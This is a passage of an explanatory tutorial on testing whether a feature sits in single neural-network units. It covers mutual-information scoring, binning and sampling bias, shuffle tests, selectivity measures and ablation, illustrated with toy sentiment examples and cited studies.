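# Finding a feature in single neurons: mutual information and ablation tests

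## What it means for a feature to sit in one unit

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple computing elements. Training sets the strength of the connections between these elements, and nobody specifies what each one should do. A trained network may sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, or pick the right verb for a plural subject, without anyone knowing where inside it the relevant information lies. That information may lie in a single element. Researchers often test this possibility in two steps. They first score every element by how much its output reveals about the information, usually using mutual information, a measure from information theory. Then they remove the highest-scoring elements and check whether the network performs worse.

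Both steps take little compute, but their results are easy to misinterpret because "the feature is in this neuron" can mean several different things.

### A small network

Suppose a network judges film reviews from only three numbers: the count of praise words, the count of complaint words and the total word count. These numbers feed three *units*, the network's computing elements, which many papers call "neurons". Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, which here replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's *activation* for that review.

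Suppose units A and B both compute the number of praise words in a review minus the number of complaint words, and unit C computes the review's length in words. The review "A wonderful, moving film with one dull scene" has two words of praise, one of complaint and eight words in all, so the activations are 1, 1 and 8. An output unit takes a weighted sum of the three activations, and the network classifies the review as positive if the sum exceeds one half.

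Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a *layer*. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the activations of layer l as a function of the previous layer's activations, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), starting from the input, a⁽⁰⁾ = x. Real layers have many more than three units. In networks that process images by sliding small filters across the picture, "unit" usually means a whole feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces.

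A *factor* is the property of the input that the researcher is looking for, such as the sentiment of a review, the class of an image, or the grammatical number of a subject. Every example has a label for the factor. In the toy case, the factor is sentiment, and a review counts as positive exactly when praise outnumbers complaint.

### Local, sparse and distributed codes

A network can store a factor in a local, sparse or distributed way, depending on the fraction of active units that carry it. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) make this distinction in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, where they look for grammatical number in a language model with two hidden layers of 650 units each. The triples below show the difference using three units. Each activation is either 0 or 1, and a dot marks an activation that follows something other than sentiment.

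| Code | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Local | (1, ·, ·) | (0, ·, ·) |
| Sparse | (1, 0, ·) or (0, 1, ·) | (0, 0, ·) |
| Distributed | (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) |

In the local code, the first unit alone shows whether a review is positive. In the sparse code, a small group of units shows this. The first unit might respond to praise for the acting and the second to praise for the story, and activity in either means a positive review. In the distributed code, no single unit is enough, because each is active for two thirds of the positive patterns and one third of the negative ones. Classifying every review correctly requires counting the active units, with two or more of the three meaning positive.

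Removing a unit harms some of these codes more than others. Suppose the first unit is fixed at zero, all the patterns within each class are equally common, and half the reviews are positive. Accuracy then drops from 100% to 50%, which is chance, in the local code, to 75% in the sparse code, and to 67% in the distributed code. The drop in the distributed code is this large only because the count is over three units; if it were over several hundred, losing one would barely change accuracy. Lakretz and colleagues similarly reasoned that if a small set of units encodes grammatical number, removing those units should cause a drastic drop in performance. Brains face the same trade-off between a code that is easy to read and one that is robust. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* notes that in sparse codes a few spikes from a few cells are enough to convey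 a meaning, but losing those cells means losing percepts or memories.

Neuroscientists often use "sparse" in another sense, for the proportion of neurons active at one time, whatever those neurons carry. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses an index of this kind for N units with activations r:

s = (1 − (Σr)² / (N·Σr²)) / (1 − 1/N)

The pattern (1, 0, 0) scores 1, the local extreme. The pattern (1, 1, 0) scores 0.5, and (1, 1, 1), a dense code, scores 0. Nearly every unit in a layer may be active while only one carries sentiment, so the fraction of units that are active can differ from the fraction that carry a particular factor. The second fraction is the relevant one when looking for a single factor.

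### Carried, used, held nowhere else

Writers often conflate three claims when they call a factor "localised". The first is that a unit *carries* the factor, meaning that its activation predicts the label. The second is that the network *uses* the unit, meaning that the output depends on that activation for information about the factor. The third is that no other units hold enough of this information to replace that unit, and only this claim justifies the word "localised".

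These properties can differ in the toy network. Suppose its output unit gives A a weight of 1, and B and C a weight of 0. Sentiment can be read from A's activation, which is zero for negative reviews and at least 1 for positive ones, and equally well from B's, so both units carry the factor. The network uses only A, since B's activation could take any value without changing the output. Yet sentiment is not localised in A, because B holds a perfect copy that a little further training could bring into use by changing one weight.

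People who study brains make the same distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate internal states that carry information from states that hold it in a usable format, and both from states that the system actually uses. They stress that a state can hold highly relevant information in an easily decodable form and still play no causal role. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call a neural response "sensitive" to a feature if it carries information about it, and "functional" if later processes rely on it. Unit B is like one of their examples, a brain area that only receives activity spilling over from the area that does the processing.

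"Held nowhere else" also needs a limit, or it would never be true. Processing cannot add information about the input. As Pohl and colleagues point out, sensitivity to a feature can only stay the same or fall from earlier stages to later ones. So the first layer of any network, and the raw text before it, hold at least as much information about sentiment as unit A does, though it may not be in a convenient format. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, which already contains the information about which object is in view, but a great deal of processing has to happen before a simple decoder could extract it. The claim that a factor sits in one unit is therefore best read as being about the other units of the same layer, or about information in a form that the next layer could use.

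### Necessary and sufficient

A unit is *necessary* for an ability if the network loses the ability when the unit's activation stops depending on the input. It is *sufficient* if its activation is enough to produce the right output when the other units in the layer carry no information about the factor.

If A and B each have a weight of 1, the answer stays right when either one is removed, because a positive review still drives the other to at least 1 and keeps the sum above one half. Each unit is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and every review comes out negative only when both are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, the output needs both units, so each is necessary but not sufficient.

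Heimersheim and Nanda discuss activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Copying from a clean run into a corrupted one tests sufficiency, and copying in the other direction tests necessity. If a researcher patches one unit at a time, the sufficiency test misses both inputs of an AND gate and the necessity test misses both inputs of an OR gate. Trained networks contain something like OR gates, because some components contribute to a task only when another component fails, which makes the failed component look less important than it was. In work by McGrath and colleagues that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

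*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states the general point that if several components are each sufficient to flip the output, patching in any one of them flips it whatever the others do, but this doesn't show whether any of them is indispensable. The effect of patching depends on how much a component's activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removal depends on its activation for the current input. Without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other.

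Removing neurons one at a time can also mislead for reasons other than copies. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a tiny network with twelve inputs and six outputs to play the arcade game Space Invaders, then damaged every part of it. Silencing neuron 0, along with all eleven of its connections, had little effect on the score. Yet cutting only one of those connections, the loop from neuron 0 back to itself, hurt performance more than cutting any other connection in the network. When they removed neurons in many different combinations and averaged what each contributed, neuron 0 ranked as the most influential.

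Scoring tests only the first claim. A high score shows that the unit carries the factor, but not whether anything downstream depends on it. Joshi and colleagues place such evidence on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, where one observes that two things go together. Their running example is refusal, when a language model declines to answer a harmful request. If an activation h predicts refusal y, so that p(y | h) differs from p(y), then refusal is decodable there. Showing that the model computes refusal there requires the next rung, where the researcher sets h to a chosen value and sees whether refusals change.

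Removing a unit is an intervention of this kind, and it bears on the second claim. If performance drops, the network was using the unit, at least for the inputs tested and the value that replaced the activation. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the unit may be idle, as B was in the first wiring, or the network may contain a working copy of it.

Neither step settles the third claim. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, describes a separate test for *sufficiency*, the reverse of ordinary removal, in which researchers switch off everything except the chosen parts and see whether the behaviour survives. Passing both the removal and sufficiency tests is still not enough, because in the first wiring A is necessary and sufficient, but B still has the copy. To find that copy, a researcher has to examine the remaining units directly,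 for instance by training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the factor from their activations. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe a successful ablation, the technical word for removal, as "not yet a unique localisation".

### Where the two steps come from

Both steps came to machine learning from neuroscience. Scoring descends from single-cell recordings, in which an experimenter shows an animal a series of stimuli and notes which ones make a given neuron fire. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, which raised the question of how specialised a cell could get. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic units" that fire only for a particular object or category. They became better known as "grandmother cells", a name from a joke Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. Barwich (2019), *The Value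 of Failure in Science*, retells it. A fictional surgeon cut out the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother. The patient still understood what a mother was but had lost every association with his own, and the surgeon moved on to grandmother cells. The joke describes an ablation, though of many cells rather than one. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the surgeon destroys several thousand neurons.

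Researchers later recorded human neurons that responded both to pictures of one actress and to her written name. Barwich argues that these are a case of sparse coding, since a cell that fired for Jennifer Aniston also fired for her co-star Lisa Kudrow. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) argues from sampling that an experimenter could never hope to find the only cell for a concept, so finding one implies that there are many. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) doubts that such cells do anything, because there are no reported cases of a patient losing the ability to recognize just one highly familiar object. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if each concept has many cells, the loss of a few would go unnoticed whether or not the brain uses them.

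The idea of removing units to learn what they do comes from the study of brain damage. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a man who had lost fluent speech after a stroke but still understood what others said. The man had a lesion in his left frontal lobe. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that Broca then found similar lesions in eight more patients. Removal can show what causes a behavior, which recording cannot, but the damage from a stroke is not confined to a single region. According to *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, modern scans showed that the damage Broca had described was larger than he thought. Artificial networks avoid this problem. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) notes that a researcher can record every unit's response to any input and silence exactly the units of interest.

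### What a single-unit feature would be good for

If a feature sat in one unit, people could read it there without building extra tools, watch it while the network runs, or change it by overwriting one number. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, give trust as the reason to look for such units, especially in medicine, where a doctor may want to know what a prediction is based on. Hopes of finding them rose after 2017, when researchers reported a "sentiment neuron" in a language model trained on product reviews.

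These uses depend on different claims. Monitoring a factor requires only a unit that carries it, though if the network doesn't use that unit, the reading may differ from what the network acts on. Editing requires a unit that the network uses, and results have been disappointing. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe predicted a property accurately, but pushing the activations in the direction it found did not reliably change behaviour. Erasing a factor permanently is the most demanding use, since it works only if nothing else in the network holds a copy.

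## Measuring how much a unit tells about a factor

Mutual information measures how well a unit carries a factor. Neuroscientists have applied it to recordings of real neurons for decades, and Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give two reasons for its appeal. It responds to any relationship between two quantities, not only linear ones, and it is expressed in bits, a meaningful scale that often makes different experiments comparable. A unit that is active for one-star and five-star reviews but not for three-star ones has almost no correlation with the rating but high mutual information with it.

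### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone observes it. If T takes each value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

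Now let T stand for a unit's activation, sorted into a few levels, and Y for the factor. The conditional entropy H(T|Y) is the average uncertainty about the activation that remains once one knows the label. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y)

Swapping T and Y doesn't change the score, so it also equals H(Y) − H(Y|T), the bits of uncertainty about the factor that seeing the activation removes. It is zero when the activation and the label are independent, and it cannot exceed H(T) or H(Y). Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that a unit's activation may have high entropy while following something irrelevant to the task. The review-length unit in the toy network did this.

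A unit's mutual information with a factor can't exceed the factor's entropy, which is low when the factor is rare. Two equally common sentiment classes have an entropy of 1 bit, so a perfect sentiment unit scores 1 bit. If only one review in a hundred mentions a refund, that factor's entropy is 0.081 bits, and even a perfect refund detector can't score higher. Some researchers therefore rescale the score to run from 0 to 1 before comparing factors.

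### Scoring two units

To score a unit, a researcher runs labelled examples, preferably ones left out of training, through the trained network and records the unit's activation for each. A language model computes an activation at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher must choose one number per review, such as the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. A feature map in an image network also has many activations, which the researcher must reduce to one number per image. The researcher then sorts the activations into bins and counts how many examples of each class fall into each bin. Dividing these counts by the total number of examples gives the joint frequencies, which the researcher uses to calculate the entropies. After repeating this for every unit, the researcher ranks the units by score.

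This example uses 500 positive and 500 negative reviews and two units, A and B, that are each either on or off. These are different units from A and B in the toy network.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 450 | 50 |
| A off | 50 | 450 |
| B on | 100 | 0 |
| B off | 400 | 500 |

Unit A is on for half of all reviews, so H(T) is 1 bit. It is on for 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative reviews, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty within each group. So H(T|Y) is 0.469 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

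Unit B is on for a tenth of all reviews, so H(T) is only 0.469 bits. It is on for 20% of the positive reviews, which leaves 0.722 bits, and for none of the negative ones, which leaves zero. The average is 0.361 bits, so the mutual information is 0.469 − 0.361 = 0.108 bits.

B scores low because it is on for only one review in ten. Those reviews are all positive, but when B is off, 400 of the remaining 900 reviews are also positive, and the uncertainty is 0.991 bits, hardly less than without knowing B's state. Mutual information averages over all reviews, so A scores about five times higher than B, even though A is wrong one time in ten whether it is on or off and B is never wrong when it is on. A measure of selectivity such as the class selectivity index would rank B above A. Mutual information also ignores direction, so a unit that was on for 450 negative and 50 positive reviews would get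 the same 0.531 bits as A.

### Where to put the bins

A and B needed no bins, but most activations are real numbers, and their score depends on where the researcher places the bin boundaries. Suppose a unit's activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for negative reviews and between 1 and 2 for positive ones. A boundary at 1 gives the full 1 bit. A boundary at 0.5 groups half of the negative reviews with the positive ones and gives 0.311 bits. A single bin from 0 to 2 gives 0 bits.

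Very narrow bins have the opposite effect and inflate the score. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with 512 examples in four equally common classes, whose labels have an entropy of 2 bits. If the bins are wider than the gaps between the classes, most examples share one bin and the score is close to zero. If the bins are so narrow that most examples have one to themselves, the score is close to the maximum of 2 bits, even for activations unrelated to the classes. *Limitations to estimating mutual information in large neural populations* (2020) gives the general argument that when every response is distinct, an estimate from raw counts equals the entropy of the stimuli, however the responses and stimuli are actually related.

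Fixed bins also make the score depend on the scale of the activations. True mutual information stays the same when every activation is multiplied by ten, but Geiger notes that shrinking the activations has the same effect on a binned score as widening the bins. Two units that separate the classes equally well can therefore get different scores because one has larger weights. Fitting the bins to each unit's range avoids this, as does cutting at a natural threshold, such as zero for units that replace negative sums with zero. Amjad and colleagues cut at a threshold to make two bins and found that finer bins hardly changed the ranking.

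### When the true value is infinite

The choice of bins became central to a dispute over a more ambitious use of mutual information. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tracked how much information each layer of a network had about the network's input, rather than about a label. They reported that layers first gain information and later lose some of it, and proposed that this compression explains why trained networks do well on new examples.

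Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, showed that the mutual information between a network's input and its activations is usually infinite. Most networks are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same activation. If activations are real numbers of unlimited precision, two different inputs almost always produce activations that differ in some decimal place, so the activation identifies the input exactly. Identifying an input from a continuous range takes infinitely many bits. For a finite dataset the mutual information is finite, but it stays the same whatever the network has learned. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed this with a set of 4,096 inputs. As they narrowed the bins used to group activations, the estimates for every stage of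 training converged on 12 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 4,096.

So the reported compression had to come from the bins. Saxe and colleagues reproduced it using 30 equal bins in a network of tanh units, whose activations lie between −1 and 1. The compression disappeared when they switched to units that replace negative sums with zero and spread 100 bins over the range of activations. A model with a single hidden unit shows why. As training increases a tanh unit's weight, its activations move towards −1 and 1. Nearly all inputs then land in the two outermost bins, so the score falls towards 1 bit. The other kind of unit has no upper limit on its activation, and its score keeps rising. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen later confirmed that different ways of binning give qualitatively different results, some in favour of the compression theory and some against it.

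The mutual information between a unit and sentiment cannot be infinite, because a factor with two labels carries at most 1 bit. Geiger accepts that an estimate of information about a label can be close to the true value if the bins are suitable and the dataset is large. But the bin width determines how small a difference in activation can be and still count. Saxe and colleagues compare binning to adding noise of a certain size to the activation after the network has computed it, and object that the network has no such noise. The units in the next layer may respond to differences that binning hides, or ignore differences that it preserves.

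Goldfeld and colleagues dealt with the objection by adding a small random number to every hidden unit's output during both training and use. This noise makes the mutual information finite and a property of the network itself. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors on its validation images without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. The approach suits networks trained for study, but it is less useful for an existing model because adding noise changes the model being examined.

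### Information from chance

If a unit's activation has nothing to do with the class, its true mutual information is zero. But in a finite sample, each class will fill the bins a little differently by chance, and any difference raises the score. Ince and colleagues simulated a neuron that responded identically to two stimuli, with 40 trials of each, and still obtained positive information. Averaging over many units does not help, because the errors all tend in the same direction.

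When the sample is large and every bin can occur in every class, the average inflation is approximately

(bins − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the number of examples. For the 1,000 reviews, with two bins and two classes, it comes to 0.0007 bits, which is negligible beside the 0.108 of unit B. With 30 bins, ten classes and 1,000 examples it is 29 × 9 / 1,386, or about 0.19 bits. A useless unit in that second study would appear to carry more information than unit B does.

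The inflation can change how units rank because it depends on how many bins each unit fills. A unit whose activations spread over all 30 bins gets the full 0.19 bits, while one whose activations fall in only two gets 0.0065. Ince and colleagues describe the same problem in neuroscience. The exact timing of a neuron's spikes allows many more distinct responses than a simple count of them, so timing can look more informative than it is.

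The simplest correction is to subtract the expected inflation, using a formula from Panzeri and Treves (1996), *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*. To use it, the researcher has to know how many bins each class could fill, and counting the ones it did fill gives too low a number. Extrapolation avoids this count. Halving the data doubles the inflation, so if a unit scores 0.30 bits on all the examples and 0.40 on random halves, 0.10 of the first figure is inflation and the corrected score is 0.20. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, used extrapolation on recordings of up to 11,523 mouse neurons. They computed the information for several fractions of the data and extrapolated linearly to an infinite amount.

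Collecting more data is the safest remedy. In one simulation by Ince and colleagues, the inflation became negligible once there were at least 32 trials per stimulus for every possible response. With 30 bins and ten classes, that ratio would require about 9,600 examples instead of 1,000. Collecting that many is difficult when recording from an animal but usually easy when running a network, unless labels are scarce.

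### Estimates without bins

Nearest-neighbour estimators replace bins with distances. For a labelled factor, one takes each review in turn and finds the distance from its activation to the k-th closest activation among reviews with the same label. One then counts how many reviews of any label, m, lie within that distance. With N reviews in all and N_y with that label, the mutual information is roughly the average of

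log₂ (k·N / (m·N_y))

If the unit separates the classes perfectly, all the close neighbours share the review's label, so m equals k. With two classes of equal size, the result is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the unit is uninformative, half of the close neighbours have the other label, so m is about 2k and the result is zero. The exact version replaces the logarithms with a related function that corrects for small counts. The resolution is now fine where activations are dense and coarse where they are sparse. When a unit often outputs exactly zero, many of the distances tie at zero, and software usually breaks these ties by adding a tiny random number.

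*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) applies an estimator of this type to language models, to measure how well a model's activations for a concept in one language predict those for the same concept in another. The results closely followed those from ordinary correlations. Saxe and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour estimator and got much the same results as with binning. This estimator doesn't solve the problem of infinite mutual information, because it gives a finite number for any finite sample, even when the true value is infinite.

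The Gaussian copula method is faster and makes a stronger assumption. It ranks the activations and replaces each one with the value that would have the same rank in a bell curve. If the factor is numerical, such as a star rating, it gets the same treatment. The mutual information then depends only on the correlation ρ between the two transformed quantities:

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits and one of 0.8 gives 0.74 bits. Because the method uses only ranks, the scale of the activations no longer matters. However, the method detects only relationships that run mainly in one direction. The unit that is active for one-star and five-star reviews would score near zero, even though detecting such relationships is one of the main reasons to prefer mutual information to correlation.

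### Testing thousands of units

A shuffle test shows how high a unit could score by luck. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the examples, which destroys any real relationship between labels and activations but preserves the class sizes and the distribution of activations. Recomputing the score over many shuffles gives the range expected from chance, including the inflation. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. In the case with 30 bins and ten classes, shuffled scores would mostly fall within about 0.03 bits of 0.19, so a real score of 0.20 would be consistent with chance.

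Testing each unit separately produces many false positives when there are many units. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty units that carry no information about the factor will pass. Picking the top-ranked unit makes this worse. In the same case, the best of 10,000 such units would score about a quarter of a bit and look like a discovery.

In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Each network had 250 hidden units. It received two noisy signals and a cue showing which one mattered, and had to decide whether that signal was positive or negative. They used the Gaussian copula method to measure the mutual information between each unit's activity and the sign of the relevant signal. To estimate how much information would appear by chance,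 they shuffled each unit's activity in time 10,000 times.

They then applied Holm's procedure, which limited the probability that even one useless unit would pass to 1%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 250 tests, the smallest has to be below 0.01/250, the next below 0.01/249, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first failure. The first threshold, 0.00004, is smaller than the 0.0001 steps in which 10,000 shuffles can measure p-values. A unit can therefore pass it only if no shuffle matches its score, and then only if the researcher treats that as a p-value of zero or fits a smooth curve to the shuffled scores. The results agreed with a separate analysis of the network's dynamics, in which Kononov and colleagues had sorted the units into groups by when they were active. The information scores showed that one group carried positive signals and another negative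 ones.

The problem is much larger when a search covers many factors. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, looked for units that respond to particular medical diagnoses in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. With 192 units in each of 24 layers, and 660 diagnoses and groups of diagnoses, there were about three million pairs to test. Around 150,000 of them would pass an uncorrected test at 0.05 by chance. The researchers shuffled the patients but kept each patient's diagnoses together, since some diagnoses tend to occur with others. To correct for the number of pairs, they used a maximum statistic, comparing each real score with the highest score that each shuffle produced anywhere in the network. Fewer than 1% of the units passed their combined test for information and selectivity.

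In an earlier study of TabPFN, Knauer and Rodner used a p-value that only ranked units against each other. A unit's p-value for information was the fraction of units that scored at least as high. Some unit always ranks first, however weak its link to the diagnosis, and the lowest possible p-value among 2,304 units is 1/2,304. Correcting for the number of pairs then raises it to 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledged that significance in their study therefore depended on selectivity alone. The best pair was significant for two of the four medical predictions they examined, and the diagnoses were transport accidents and congenital malformations. Neither was among the leading diagnoses in the later study. That study also used a newer version of the network and dropped diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases, so the change of test may not fully explain the difference.

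Passing a shuffle test shows only that a score is above zero. With a million reviews, a unit that carried 0.00001 bits about sentiment would pass easily. The size of the score also matters, and estimating it fairly for a unit picked from the top of a long list requires fresh examples.

### Positional neurons in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) shows how much scoring can reveal without removing any units. The study searched OPT, a set of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022, for units that respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the text is about. The units examined are in the models' feed-forward layers and replace negative sums with zero, so each is either off (zero) or on (above zero), which makes the bins easy to choose.

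They ran texts of 2,048 tokens through the models, taken from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. Let fr be the fraction of all tokens for which a unit is on, and fr(pos) the fraction at one position. With T = 2,048 positions, all equally common, the mutual information is

I = (1/T) Σ [ fr(pos) · log(fr(pos)/fr) + (1 − fr(pos)) · log((1 − fr(pos))/(1 − fr)) ]

where the sum runs over positions. This is the same quantity as H(T) − H(T|Y) above, written out for a unit with two states. A unit that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second scores 1 bit, the most that any on/off unit can reach.

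Voita and colleagues called a unit positional if it scored above 0.05. They chose this threshold without a shuffle test, but chance is not a serious worry here, because even with only a million tokens it would inflate the score by about 0.0015 bits on average. The threshold is low, though, so a unit that clearly depends on other things besides position can pass. For example, a unit that is on for 65% of tokens in the first half and 35% in the second scores 0.066 in bits, which is above the threshold. In nats it scores 0.046, which is below the threshold, and they do not say which base of the logarithm they used.

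For this reason, the shapes of the activation patterns are stronger evidence than the scores. Some units were on at every position in certain ranges and off at every position in others, across all three kinds of text. The clearest case is a set of ten units in the second layer of the smallest model, which switch on and off repeatedly along the text in patterns that are nearly identical except for a shift. Together they cover all the positions, and Voita and colleagues observe that none of the ten is redundant. No single unit could encode the position, because identifying one of 2,048 positions takes 11 bits and an on/off unit supplies at most one.

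Units that switch on and off repeatedly were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters but were absent from the larger ones. The larger models had units with simpler patterns, such as being off beyond a certain position. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on exact position. Training length also mattered. The small models they trained lacked the repeating patterns after 150,000 batches of text but had them after 300,000.

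When they say that none of the ten positional units is redundant, they mean that the ranges in which the units are on fit together without waste. They did not remove any of the units, so this does not show whether the model needs them.

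## From an informative unit to a selective one

A unit with a high score for sentiment may also respond to many other properties of a review, which makes its activation hard to interpret. Or it may respond only to something that tends to accompany sentiment in this dataset, such as punctuation. The mutual information between one unit and one factor can't reveal either problem because it is calculated without the other factors. Researchers therefore also measure a unit's *selectivity*, the degree to which it responds to one class or factor and not to others.

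### Measures of selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used a *class selectivity index* in ablation experiments on image classifiers. It compares a unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, μ_max, with its mean activation for all the other classes, μ_rest:

index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

If a unit's activation is never negative, the index ranges from 0, when its mean activation is the same for every class, to 1, when only one class activates it.

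With "on" counted as 1 and "off" as 0, the index can be calculated for units A and B from the table of 1,000 reviews. A is on for 90% of positive and 10% of negative reviews, so its index is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. B is on for 20% of positive reviews and no negative ones, so its index is (0.2 − 0)/(0.2 + 0) = 1.0. The index therefore ranks B above A, the reverse of their order by mutual information.

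The two measures disagree because the index ignores how often a unit responds. A unit that was on for a single positive review out of the thousand would also get 1.0, while carrying about 0.001 bits. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes networks trained to have a higher index and suggests that some of them may have achieved it by keeping their units silent most of the time. The index also depends on where zero lies. A unit that outputs 10 for every negative review and 11 for every positive one separates them perfectly and carries 1 bit, but its index is 1/21, or about 0.05.

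Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that the class selectivity index misses units with a little information about every class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for five of them and off for the other five carries 1 bit of information about the class and has an index of 0.38. A unit that is on for just one class carries 0.469 bits and has an index of 1. Selectivity and information also diverged in the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues trained. Networks trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, had feature maps with lower class selectivity but more mutual information than networks trained without it.

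Amjad and colleagues proposed an alternative based on information theory, *Kullback-Leibler selectivity*. For each class y, one calculates how far the unit's activations for that class depart from its activations overall:

D(y) = Σ p(t|y) log₂ ( p(t|y) / p(t) )

Mutual information is the average of D(y) over the classes, weighted by how common they are. Kullback-Leibler selectivity is the largest D(y), so it is never lower than the mutual information. The difference is greatest for rare classes. If one review in a hundred mentions a refund, the perfect refund detector has a Kullback-Leibler selectivity of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, but only 0.081 bits of mutual information.

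For unit A, D(y) is 0.531 bits for both classes. For unit B, it is 0.064 bits for positive reviews and 0.152 bits for negative ones, so B's selectivity is 0.152 bits, still below A's 0.531. B's score comes from the negative reviews because they never activate it.

A third approach is to train a *sparse probe*, a linear classifier that predicts the factor from at most k units. With k = 1, the researcher can train a separate classifier on every unit and keep the best. With larger k, there are too many combinations to try, since even a layer of 3,072 units has 4.8 billion possible sets of three. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) first kept only the units whose mean activation differed most between the two classes. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset of those units. For larger k, they repeatedly retrained the probe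 and dropped the units with the smallest weights.

They judged probes by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the examples classified as positive that really are) with recall (the share of the positive examples that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe on unit A has 90% precision and 90% recall, while a probe on unit B has 100% precision but only 20% recall.

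| Measure | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.531 bits | 0.108 bits |
| Class selectivity index | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Kullback-Leibler selectivity | 0.531 bits | 0.152 bits |
| F1 score of a one-unit probe | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The choice of measure has affected what researchers concluded about real networks. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues compared several measures on 5,210 units of AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 classes. Other researchers had called a unit in such a network an "object detector" if most of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same kind of object. Gale and colleagues found that this measure and the class selectivity index both gave misleadingly high scores. The most selective units missed many images of their supposed class, responded to many images of other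 classes, or both.

With so many classes, even a small rate of false alarms matters. A unit that is on for 90% of the images in one class and 1% of all other images has a class selectivity index of 0.98. Gale and colleagues used about 720,000 images, so an average class has about 720. The unit would be on for about 650 images of its own class and about 7,200 of other classes. Gale and colleagues therefore recommend reporting hit rates and false-alarm rates.

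### Correlated factors

None of these measures can distinguish a unit that responds to the factor from one that responds to something correlated with it. Suppose a unit is on when a review contains an exclamation mark and off when it doesn't. Of the 500 positive reviews, 400 have an exclamation mark, as do 100 of the 500 negative ones. The unit therefore matches sentiment 80% of the time, and its mutual information with sentiment is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. That is more than twice unit B's score, although this unit would respond the same way to "Terrible!" and "Wonderful!".

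To expose this, a researcher can sort the reviews by whether they have an exclamation mark and score the unit within each group. It is on for every review in the first group and off for every review in the second, so within a group its activation reveals nothing about sentiment. The average of the two scores is zero. This average is the *conditional mutual information* between the activation T and the factor Y, given another factor Z:

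I(T;Y|Z) = Σ p(z) · I(T;Y | Z = z)

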